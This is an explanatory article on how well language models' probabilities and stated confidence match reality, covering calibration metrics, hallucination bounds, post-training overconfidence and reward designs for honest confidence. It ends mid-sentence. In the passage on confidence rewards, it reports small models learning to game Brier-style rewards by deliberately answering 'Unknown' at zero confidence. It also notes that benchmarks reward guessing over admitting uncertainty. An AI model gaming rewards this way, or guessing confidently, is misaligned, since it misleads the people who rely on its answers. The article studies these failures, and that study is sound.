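The probabilities a model writes in its answers, unlike its token probabilities, need not add up to one. A model might write that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% and, in another conversation, that the chance it will stay dry tomorrow is 40%. A program can divide both numbers by their total of 110% to get 64% and 36%. This makes them consistent, but doesn't show which of the original numbers was wrong.

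A model's stated chance of rain is also generated text. If the model gives "70" a probability of 60% and "80" a probability of 40% as the next token, the stated chance will vary from one attempt to the next. A model that describes a distribution correctly may still write out poor numbers for it. When Arabi and colleagues asked their small model to list outcomes with their probabilities, the lists' median total variation distance from the correct probabilities was 0.71, where 1 is the worst possible. The lists were about as wrong as the model's random draws.

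Wagner and Abend accept that written probabilities are often poorly calibrated. They see this as a weakness in the models' knowledge and reasoning, which developers can reduce with ordinary post-training because the goal is sound. To remove a preference for "heads" from the token probabilities, developers would have to change the training text or the training objective, as Arabi and colleagues did.

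Listing every probability also becomes impractical when there are many possible outcomes. A model can list the chances of six horses in a race, but not of every story it might write. For complicated events, Wagner and Abend suggest that models use their reasoning to build an explicit statistical model, such as a Bayesian network, which links events through conditional probabilities. The probabilities calculated from a properly specified network always add up to one, but they are only as accurate as the structure and numbers the language model supplies.

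## Calibration of pretrained models

Calibration has to be measured over many answers, because a single right or wrong answer can neither confirm nor refute a probability of 70%. Researchers record a confidence score for each answer and check whether, for example, answers scored at 70% are right about 70% of the time. Base models are often well calibrated, even when they answer in full sentences and the score applies to the answer's meaning rather than its exact wording. This is surprising, because pretraining only trains them to predict the next token.

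### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's share of correct answers against its average confidence. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the usual formula:

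$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 75 of them are right. It gives another 100 answers a confidence of 0.6, and 60 of them are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.15 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the answers, so the error is $0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.075$.

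The result can depend heavily on the bins. If 75 answers in the second group had also been right, the model would be overconfident by 0.15 in one group and underconfident by 0.15 in the other, for an error of 0.15. But with all 200 answers in one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 75%, and the error would be zero. Small bins can instead inflate the error. Even a perfectly calibrated model will rarely get exactly 60 of 100 answers right at a confidence of 0.6, and the formula counts every chance deviation as an error.

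The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A right answer given 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 0.81. The table compares three ways to assign confidence to the same 200 answers, of which 135 are right.

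| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 0.75 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.214 |
| 0.675 for every answer | 0 | 0.219 |

The last row uses the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that this trick can push the calibration error towards zero. The second row still has a better Brier score, because that score is lowest on average only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining has the same property.

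### Calibration, usefulness and the choice of questions

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling true statements from false ones. Suppose half of 1,000 statements are true and a model gives each one a probability of 50%. Its calibration error is zero, the same as that of a model that gives 100% to the true statements and 0% to the false ones. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.25 for the first model and 0 for the second.

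A model can also be poorly calibrated and still rank its answers well. If its confidence is always ten points too high, the error doesn't change the ranking, and a developer can correct the numbers by subtracting ten points.

Calibration also depends on the set of questions. For example, a model might assign 70% probability to each of its answers in history and chemistry, but get 90% of the history questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right. It would be perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of both, but overconfident by 20 points on the chemistry questions alone. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the questions.

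Developers now publish little evidence on how well their models are calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

### From answer letters to meanings

Early evidence came from multiple-choice questions, where the answer can be a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that base models' probabilities for the answer letters were often well calibrated, and that calibration improved with model size. In 2023 OpenAI published a similar result for the base version of GPT-4.

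A model that is well calibrated on single tokens may not be well calibrated on open questions, where one answer can have many wordings. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026) tested whether calibration carries over to such questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question from each model at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning, much as Kuhn and colleagues did. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's semantic confidence. For full-sentence answers, a second language model first extracted a short answer. On trivia questions, it also grouped answers such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA", while on mathematics questions comparing the final results was enough. The researchers then checked how often the largest group's answer was right at each level of confidence.

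### How next-token training could produce semantic calibration

The explanation proposed by Nakkiran and colleagues starts from what a miscalibrated model could gain. Suppose that on questions where a model's semantic confidence is 70%, its top answer is right only 60% of the time. One could multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by the same factor, $e^{\tau}$, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. If $c$ is the confidence and $a$ is the accuracy, the average cross-entropy penalty changes by

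$$\Delta(\tau) = \ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\tau$$

The slope at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$, here 0.10, so making $\tau$ slightly negative reduces the penalty. The best factor is about 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the average penalty per answer by 0.023. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero and no factor reduces the penalty.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is perfectly calibrated for its top answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind, even one that varies with the level of confidence, would lower its loss. They also prove that a model is close to calibrated exactly when such adjustments could lower its loss only slightly. These results hold for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping answers. They do not show that training produces such a model, and showing that takes two more steps.

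| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration is the same as having no such adjustment that lowers the loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no improvement that the model could easily have learned | Assumption, with a proof of a related but weaker result |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Conjecture, with a proof that a small circuit could compute the adjustment |

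The assumption in the second row is fairly mild. It requires only that training has already made the easy improvements, not that the model is the best possible predictor. In 2024 Jarosław Błasiok and colleagues proved a similar result for ordinary neural networks. If a small network can represent a set of adjustments to the predictions, then those adjustments would do little to improve the best network in a family of slightly larger ones.

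The conjecture in the third row arises because a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it has to change the probabilities of the first token, before the answer is complete. Each candidate token's probability should be multiplied by $1 - g + g\,e^{\tau}$, where $g$ is the chance that the response will end up meaning Paris after that token. For the first token "Paris", $g$ is almost 1, so its probability is multiplied by about 0.64, the factor from above. If "The" is equally likely to lead to "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Rome", its factor is 0.82.

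The model therefore needs an estimate of its own eventual answer at every point, including before the first token. It does not need an estimate of whether that answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit could compute the adjusted probabilities from such estimates, although a network that can represent this calculation may still fail to learn it.

According to the theory, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but models trained with objectives other than cross-entropy may not be. Calibration may also fail when a model reasons step by step, because the model often cannot predict its final answer before reasoning.

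### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The models answered questions from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4-class models).

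Each prompt included five example questions with answers in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Only the mathematics questions used chains of thought. The researchers measured error with a smoothed version of the expected calibration error to avoid sharp bin edges.

| Model and answer style | Result |
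|---|---|
| Base, word or sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, word or sentence | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four datasets, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. In the earlier multiple-choice results, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated. Good calibration doesn't make a model useful, since a small model can get most questions wrong and still have suitably low confidence.

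A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models helps separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The first was the base model Mistral-7B. The second was trained further on example instructions and responses, also with the cross-entropy penalty. The third was additionally tuned with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour responses that people or other models preferred. The preference-tuned model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

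This fits the theory, though it covers only one family of models. It also suggests that Nakkiran and colleagues' claim in the conference abstract that instruction-tuning procedures "systematically break this calibration" is too broad. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training with other objectives, but it does not rule it out.

Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident because their mistakes led to different wrong answers, so the right answer was often the most common one even when many responses were wrong. For example, if 30 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach different wrong answers, the semantic confidence is only 60%, but the most common answer is right. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always correct, although its share of the responses was well below 100%.

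The theory explains why pretraining did not correct this. To raise the probability of every solution that ends in "42", the model would have to predict "42" before solving the problem. The same base models were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so the subject matter was not the cause.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the prediction condition more directly. They added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to produce the original model's distribution of final answers straight from the question. For the chain-of-thought style, this meant skipping the reasoning. Where this training worked well, the original model was also well calibrated. The original models were well calibrated except in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and style,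 all on GSM8K, so it mostly confirms the difference between direct answers and reasoning and is weaker evidence about smaller differences.

The findings apply to questions that resemble the training text. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, is a likely exception. If most writers repeat a myth, a model that predicts their text well will give the myth a high probability. The findings also cover only the top answer, so a model could be calibrated in this sense and still divide the remaining probability badly among the others.

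### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

Calibration limits how misleading a confidence score is, but it does not prevent errors. If a model has never seen someone's birthday, it could give each of 365 dates a probability of 0.27%. Those probabilities would be perfectly calibrated, but the model would still be wrong 99.7% of the time if it wrote a date.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use this observation to derive a lower bound on false statements (hallucinations). In their simplified setting, all the training text is true and the model generates statements without a prompt. Their two main assumptions are that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another.

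The bound depends on the missing mass, which is the probability that the next true statement from the same source is absent from the training text. Nobody can observe this directly, but a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates it as the share of observations whose content appears exactly once. For example, if 200 of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people whose birthday appears only once, the next mention has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday hasn't appeared yet.

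Apart from a small correction, the bound is

$$\text{rate of false statements} \;\ge\; \text{missing mass} - \text{miscalibration}$$

With a missing mass of 20%, a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so about 20% of its output will be false. A model that only repeated its training text would make no errors, but it would give unseen statements a probability of zero. Its miscalibration would therefore be 20%, and the lower bound on its error rate would fall to zero.

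In simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that occurred once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its false statements.

Giving up calibration is not enough, however, to keep a model from producing false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the deciding factor is how much probability the model gives to statements outside its training text. In this setting all the training text is true, so any false statement must be new. A model that produces new statements will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated.

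This conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, where a model can learn a rule from some examples and apply it to new ones. The bound therefore gives little information about facts that a model can work out.

### Which errors to expect

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to prompts, to answers such as "I don't know", and to other kinds of error. They compare generating text with an easier task, which is to classify a text as valid or false. The test for this task is an equal mix of valid text and randomly chosen errors. A language model can serve as the classifier if we count a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

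$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the model's rate of generating errors, $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is its error rate as a classifier, and $|V|$ is the number of valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at the threshold $1/|E|$. It is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's output that has a probability above that threshold.

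Suppose 20% of valid text falls below the threshold and the model makes no other classification errors. Valid text makes up half of the test, so the classification error is 10%, and doubling it gives 20%. If $\delta$ is zero, 20% of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold. There are too few valid texts with such low probabilities to account for much of that output, so most of it must be errors.

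Pretraining should make $\delta$ small for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues give for semantic calibration. If $\delta$ were large, scaling up or down all the probabilities above the threshold would reduce the loss. But $\delta$ concerns only one threshold, so a small $\delta$ is a much weaker condition than a low expected calibration error.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the result again involves facts that occur once. Their share of the training examples is the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. With $N$ examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

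$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Kalai and colleagues summarise their lower bound on errors by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. For a calibrated model, the exact guarantee is lower, at about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million. They also prove that some calibrated method can keep the error close to the share of facts that appear once, so the bound cannot be much higher.

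The theory fits some known patterns. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates, although they had asked it to answer only if it knew.

The singleton rate does not explain every error. References to books and articles usually occur in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version published in *Nature*, suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such titles. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", an error unrelated to rare facts. The model received the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters, and a related model that spelled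 the word out first could count the letters reliably.

### Confidence does not dictate the answer

Wagner and Abend object to an assumption behind these bounds. They argue that a model should always give its best guess, so a calibrated confidence of 60% in an answer is no reason to give that answer 60% of the time. In their view, Kalai and Vempala apply calibration to generation without showing that it should apply.

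The assumption is reasonable for a base model sampled at a temperature of 1, because pretraining fits the frequencies with which the model produces text to those in its training data. The objection matters more for a chat assistant, which has a different goal. But always choosing the best answer does not help when the question is about a birthday that was not in the training data, since the most likely date would almost certainly be wrong. The assistant has to decline to answer to avoid a false statement.

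Kalai and colleagues agree that such errors are not inevitable in general. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. It would be miscalibrated in their sense, because it would write "I don't know" far more often than the training text does. But its confidence scores could still be well calibrated in the everyday sense, which is that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The title "Calibrated language models must hallucinate" therefore does not mean that a model with well-calibrated confidence scores in this everyday sense must give false answers.

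### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give developers an incentive to train models to guess rather than decline to answer. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

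On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. It was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, declining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, then answering scores better on average than declining only when the chance of being right is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is three points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ on average, while one with a 70% chance scores −0.2, which is worse than declining.

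In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues tested how such scoring affects a simple safeguard, in which a model generates two answers to a question and declines to respond if the answers disagree. They tested it on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models from 2025.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, without and with the safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without and with the safeguard |
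|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every score. It also helped when the researchers applied the same penalty without mentioning it, which means that much of the benefit comes from penalising errors rather than from stating the penalty. Stating the penalty still changed how the models answered. Without the safeguard, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was hidden and 0.18 when it was stated.

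When the stated penalty rose to three or nine points, all four models had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

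## How post-training changes the probabilities

Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Most chat assistants then go through further training, in which the model writes responses, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded responses more likely. The reward may come from a second model that predicts what people will prefer, or from an automatic check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution. After this training, the softmax still produces probabilities that add up to one, but they no longer estimate how often each token would come next in the pretraining text.

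### How a reward tilts the probabilities

A model that pursued only the reward could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If $p(y)$ is the new probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

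The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the base model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily it counts. The best possible probabilities are

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes them add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for $r(y)$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}$$

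The first term does not depend on $p$. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from $p^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when $p = p^*$.

Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the first answer's reward is 0.2 higher, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of the first answer then rise by a factor of $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2$, or about 7.4, from 2.3 to 17.2, which gives probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05.

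| Reward advantage of the first answer | $\beta$ | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | any | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 99% |
| −0.2 | 0.1 | 24% |

Post-training can raise the probability of an answer from 70% to 95% without any new evidence that the answer is correct. The reward might be higher for that answer because it is politer or sounds more assured. If the base model was calibrated, the answers it gave a probability of 70% were right 70% of the time. If those answers now have a probability of 95% but are still right 70% of the time, the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

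Rewarding correctness produces the same effect. On a new question, the model can only favour the answer that seems likely to earn the reward. If two answers have a 70% and a 30% chance of being right, and a right answer earns one point, their expected rewards differ by 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal model gives the first answer a probability of 99%. After such training, an answer's probability is still the chance that the model will write it, but it depends on how common the answer was under the base model, how much the reward favours it, and the penalty weight that the developer chose.

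The formula describes an optimum, and real training can stop well short of it. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded the small open model Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers presented in the prompt as a user's opinion, with $\beta$ at 0.1. After 750 training steps, the calibration error on ordinary exam questions, which contained no user opinion to agree with, had risen only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be chance.

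### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's GPT-4 report made the effect widely known in 2023 by plotting the model's calibration before and after post-training. The base model was well calibrated on exam questions, and the post-trained model was noticeably worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call the report a notable exception among developers' reports.

The GPT-4 comparison could not separate the effect of the training from that of the chat format. Chat assistant programs wrap each message in a chat template, fixed text that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two effects by testing three versions of each of six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU: the base model, the post-trained model without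 the template, and the post-trained model with it. The paper measures confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. The table shows the expected calibration error.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
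| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised calibration error by an average of 13 points and accuracy by 3.7 points. Using the template added almost 3 more points of error and 1.1 points of accuracy. The increase in error varied widely, and in each family the larger post-trained model had the smaller error.

With the template, Gemma 3 4B got 41.9% of the questions wrong and had an error of 0.421. A model that gave nearly 100% to every answer it chose would produce just such a match. (The paper describes the error as covering all four options, but near-certainty would then give only about 0.21, so the published figures seem to cover the chosen answer alone.)

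### Asking the model how sure it is

A developer can also ask the model about its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues offered each model all four options in turn, as if each were the answer, and asked how likely it was to be correct. They used three measures: p(True), a written percentage, and a choice among seven labels from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1. These are the average calibration errors over the six models:

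| Measure | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Written percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Written label | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Post-training made all three measures worse on average. The template's effect was less consistent, and it lowered the error of p(True) for three of the six models.

Verbalised confidence did much worse here than p(True), whereas Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that chat models' written confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But three of the four options offered for each question here were wrong, so a model that tends to rate any answer as likely gets a very large error. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the confidence a model writes beside an answer it has freely chosen.

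In the same experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a second bias. On average, the models gave higher confidence scores to an answer shown in the assistant's turn, as their own response, than to the same answer shown in the user's turn. The difference was 16 points for p(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for labels. Only one option can be correct, so the four confidence scores for a question should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn.

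Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having written an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. In normal use that would be reasonable, since these models get well over half of such questions right, whereas a random option is right a quarter of the time. The inference doesn't hold in the multiple-choice test, which attributed every option to the model, including ones it would never have picked, so the test probably exaggerates the problem.

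The bias also appeared on school mathematics questions, which had no answer options to choose from. Average confidence was still 10 to 20 points higher for answers presented as the model's own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the bias on MMLU too, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three measures. The effect varies greatly between models. For written percentages on MMLU, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

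The finding suggests a simple remedy, which is to paste the model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely the answer is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered the average calibration error by 10 points for p(True) and 26 points for labels. It does not change the weights, so the token probabilities of the original answer stay the same.

### Training on checked answers

Developers train many reasoning models with verifiable rewards, giving a response a point if its final answer passes an automatic check. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. They define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but 0.88 would be implausibly high for a long solution, so the figure is more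 likely an average per token.

Whether calibration became worse depends on the measure. The table gives averages over five sets of competition problems. The two versions differ in accuracy because asking for a written confidence changes the prompt.

| Measure | Token probabilities, before and after | Written confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.0%, 60.4% | 46.4%, 57.4% |
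| Expected calibration error | 0.311, 0.248 | 0.435, 0.372 |
| Error where the model is overconfident | 0.312, 0.362 | 0.426, 0.363 |
| Ranking of right above wrong answers | 0.796, 0.749 | 0.609, 0.532 |

The ordinary calibration error fell because accuracy rose more than confidence. For token probabilities, the only error measure that rose is the one in the third row, which counts only the groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. Under the paper's formula, that measure cannot exceed the ordinary error, but after training it does. The published values are therefore probably averages over the overconfident groups alone.

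The last row shows the harm most clearly. The written confidence ended up close to 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score cannot restore the lost ranking.

Ma and colleagues argue that the reward itself causes overconfidence. They prove that, without a penalty that keeps the probabilities spread out, a model can get the maximum reward by always writing the same correct response to a problem. Any division of the probability among correct responses gets the same reward, so their claim that every optimal solution has this form is too strong. But all of these solutions give wrong answers a probability of zero on the training problems. If a model stays nearly this certain of its answers on harder problems, it will be nearly certain of some wrong ones.

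### Is a sharper probability a fault?

Developers can have good reason to want sharper probabilities from a system that is meant to give its best answer. Wagner and Abend distinguish the best response from the chance of an event. By that distinction, the 95% in the worked example is a sensible policy, but it is a mistake to read it as the chance that the answer is correct.

This defence applies to the answer letters in the first MMLU experiment, but not to verbalised confidence. A model that writes "95%" beside answers that are right 70% of the time has made a false statement about the world. The defence also doesn't help a developer who relied on token probabilities to choose which answers a person should check, because few answers stand out when nearly all of them score about 0.98.

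One response is to correct the token probabilities afterwards. Sahoo used 200 questions with known answers to fit a rescaling of the four options' logprobs, which reduced the calibration error on 800 other questions by 40% to 64%. Such a correction needs labelled questions similar to those the model will face. Most recent work instead leaves the answer probabilities sharply peaked and trains the model to write an accurate confidence estimate next to its answer.

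### Rewarding an accurate confidence

A model that earns a point for a correct answer has no reason to write an honest confidence, because the reward is the same whatever it writes. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a reward, known as RLCR, that subtracts a Brier penalty. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the confidence the model writes, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

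Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The model receives an average reward of 0.40 if it states 100% confidence, 0.45 if it states 50%, and 0.49, the maximum, if it states 70%. In general, stating the true probability $p$ that an answer is right gives an average reward of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier score and the logarithmic penalty are both proper scoring rules, so an honest probability gets the best average score. But using a proper scoring rule alone as the reward is risky, because a model that deliberately answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which reward combinations avoid this. The table shows the average reward for an honest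 confidence under three of the rewards the paper compares.

| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 70% chance of being right | Deliberately wrong, at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |

A model earns more under the second reward by giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly, and more under the third by giving up on every question it is not certain of.

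Small models learned these tricks in practice. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B with the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four collections of questions. A purely logarithmic reward had the same result. With twice the penalty, accuracy barely changed on one mathematics collection and collapsed on another. On questions that required combining several documents, it fell from 63% to 53% for the easy ones and from 21% to 10% for the hard ones, as the theory predicts. The first reward in the table kept accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone. Among the rewards safe from these tricks, correctness alone generally produced the most overconfident models.

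Ma and colleagues object that even a safe combination makes the two goals compete. If confident responses are more often right, then training towards right responses also makes the model more confident, which is the wrong direction for a model that is already overconfident. Their method, DCPO, separates the two:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence.
2. The reward for correctness changes only the probabilities of the tokens before the marker.
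3. A second reward changes only the confidence tokens. It is higher the closer the written confidence is to a target, which mixes whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same problem.

In their tests, the model trained with DCPO answered 60.8% of problems correctly with a calibration error of 0.128, while the RLCR model answered 56.5% correctly with a similar error of 0.139. Ordinary training on correctness reached 60.4%, about four points above RLCR, but only 57.4% when the model also had to write a confidence. Writing a confidence therefore seems to explain most of the gap, and the Brier penalty could explain at most the remaining 0.9 points.

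In a later comparison, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found no such drawback. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested its written confidence on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight of general questions.

| Training | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: error | General: correct | General: error |
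|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |

Both repairs more than halved the error on mathematics without lowering accuracy. They helped much less on general questions, where a gap of more than 30 points remained. A developer who tested such a model only on the kind of problem it was trained on would judge it far too favourably.

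Wang and colleagues trace part of this to models using only a few confidence values. Before the extra training, fewer than 5% of the responses they sampled had a confidence below 50%. Reward training can only reinforce responses the model produces, so it rarely reinforces a value like 30%. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39 percentage points lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

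CalibSFT, the proposed remedy, trains the model on examples spread evenly across the whole range of confidence values before the reward training begins. The model learns low confidence from its wrong answers, but it learns reasoning only from its right ones. CalibSFT lowered the error for all five reward methods tested, but it requires sampling 50 responses to every training question in advance.

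### How often current models guess

A model can also deal with uncertainty by declining to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models fail to do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and reports what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

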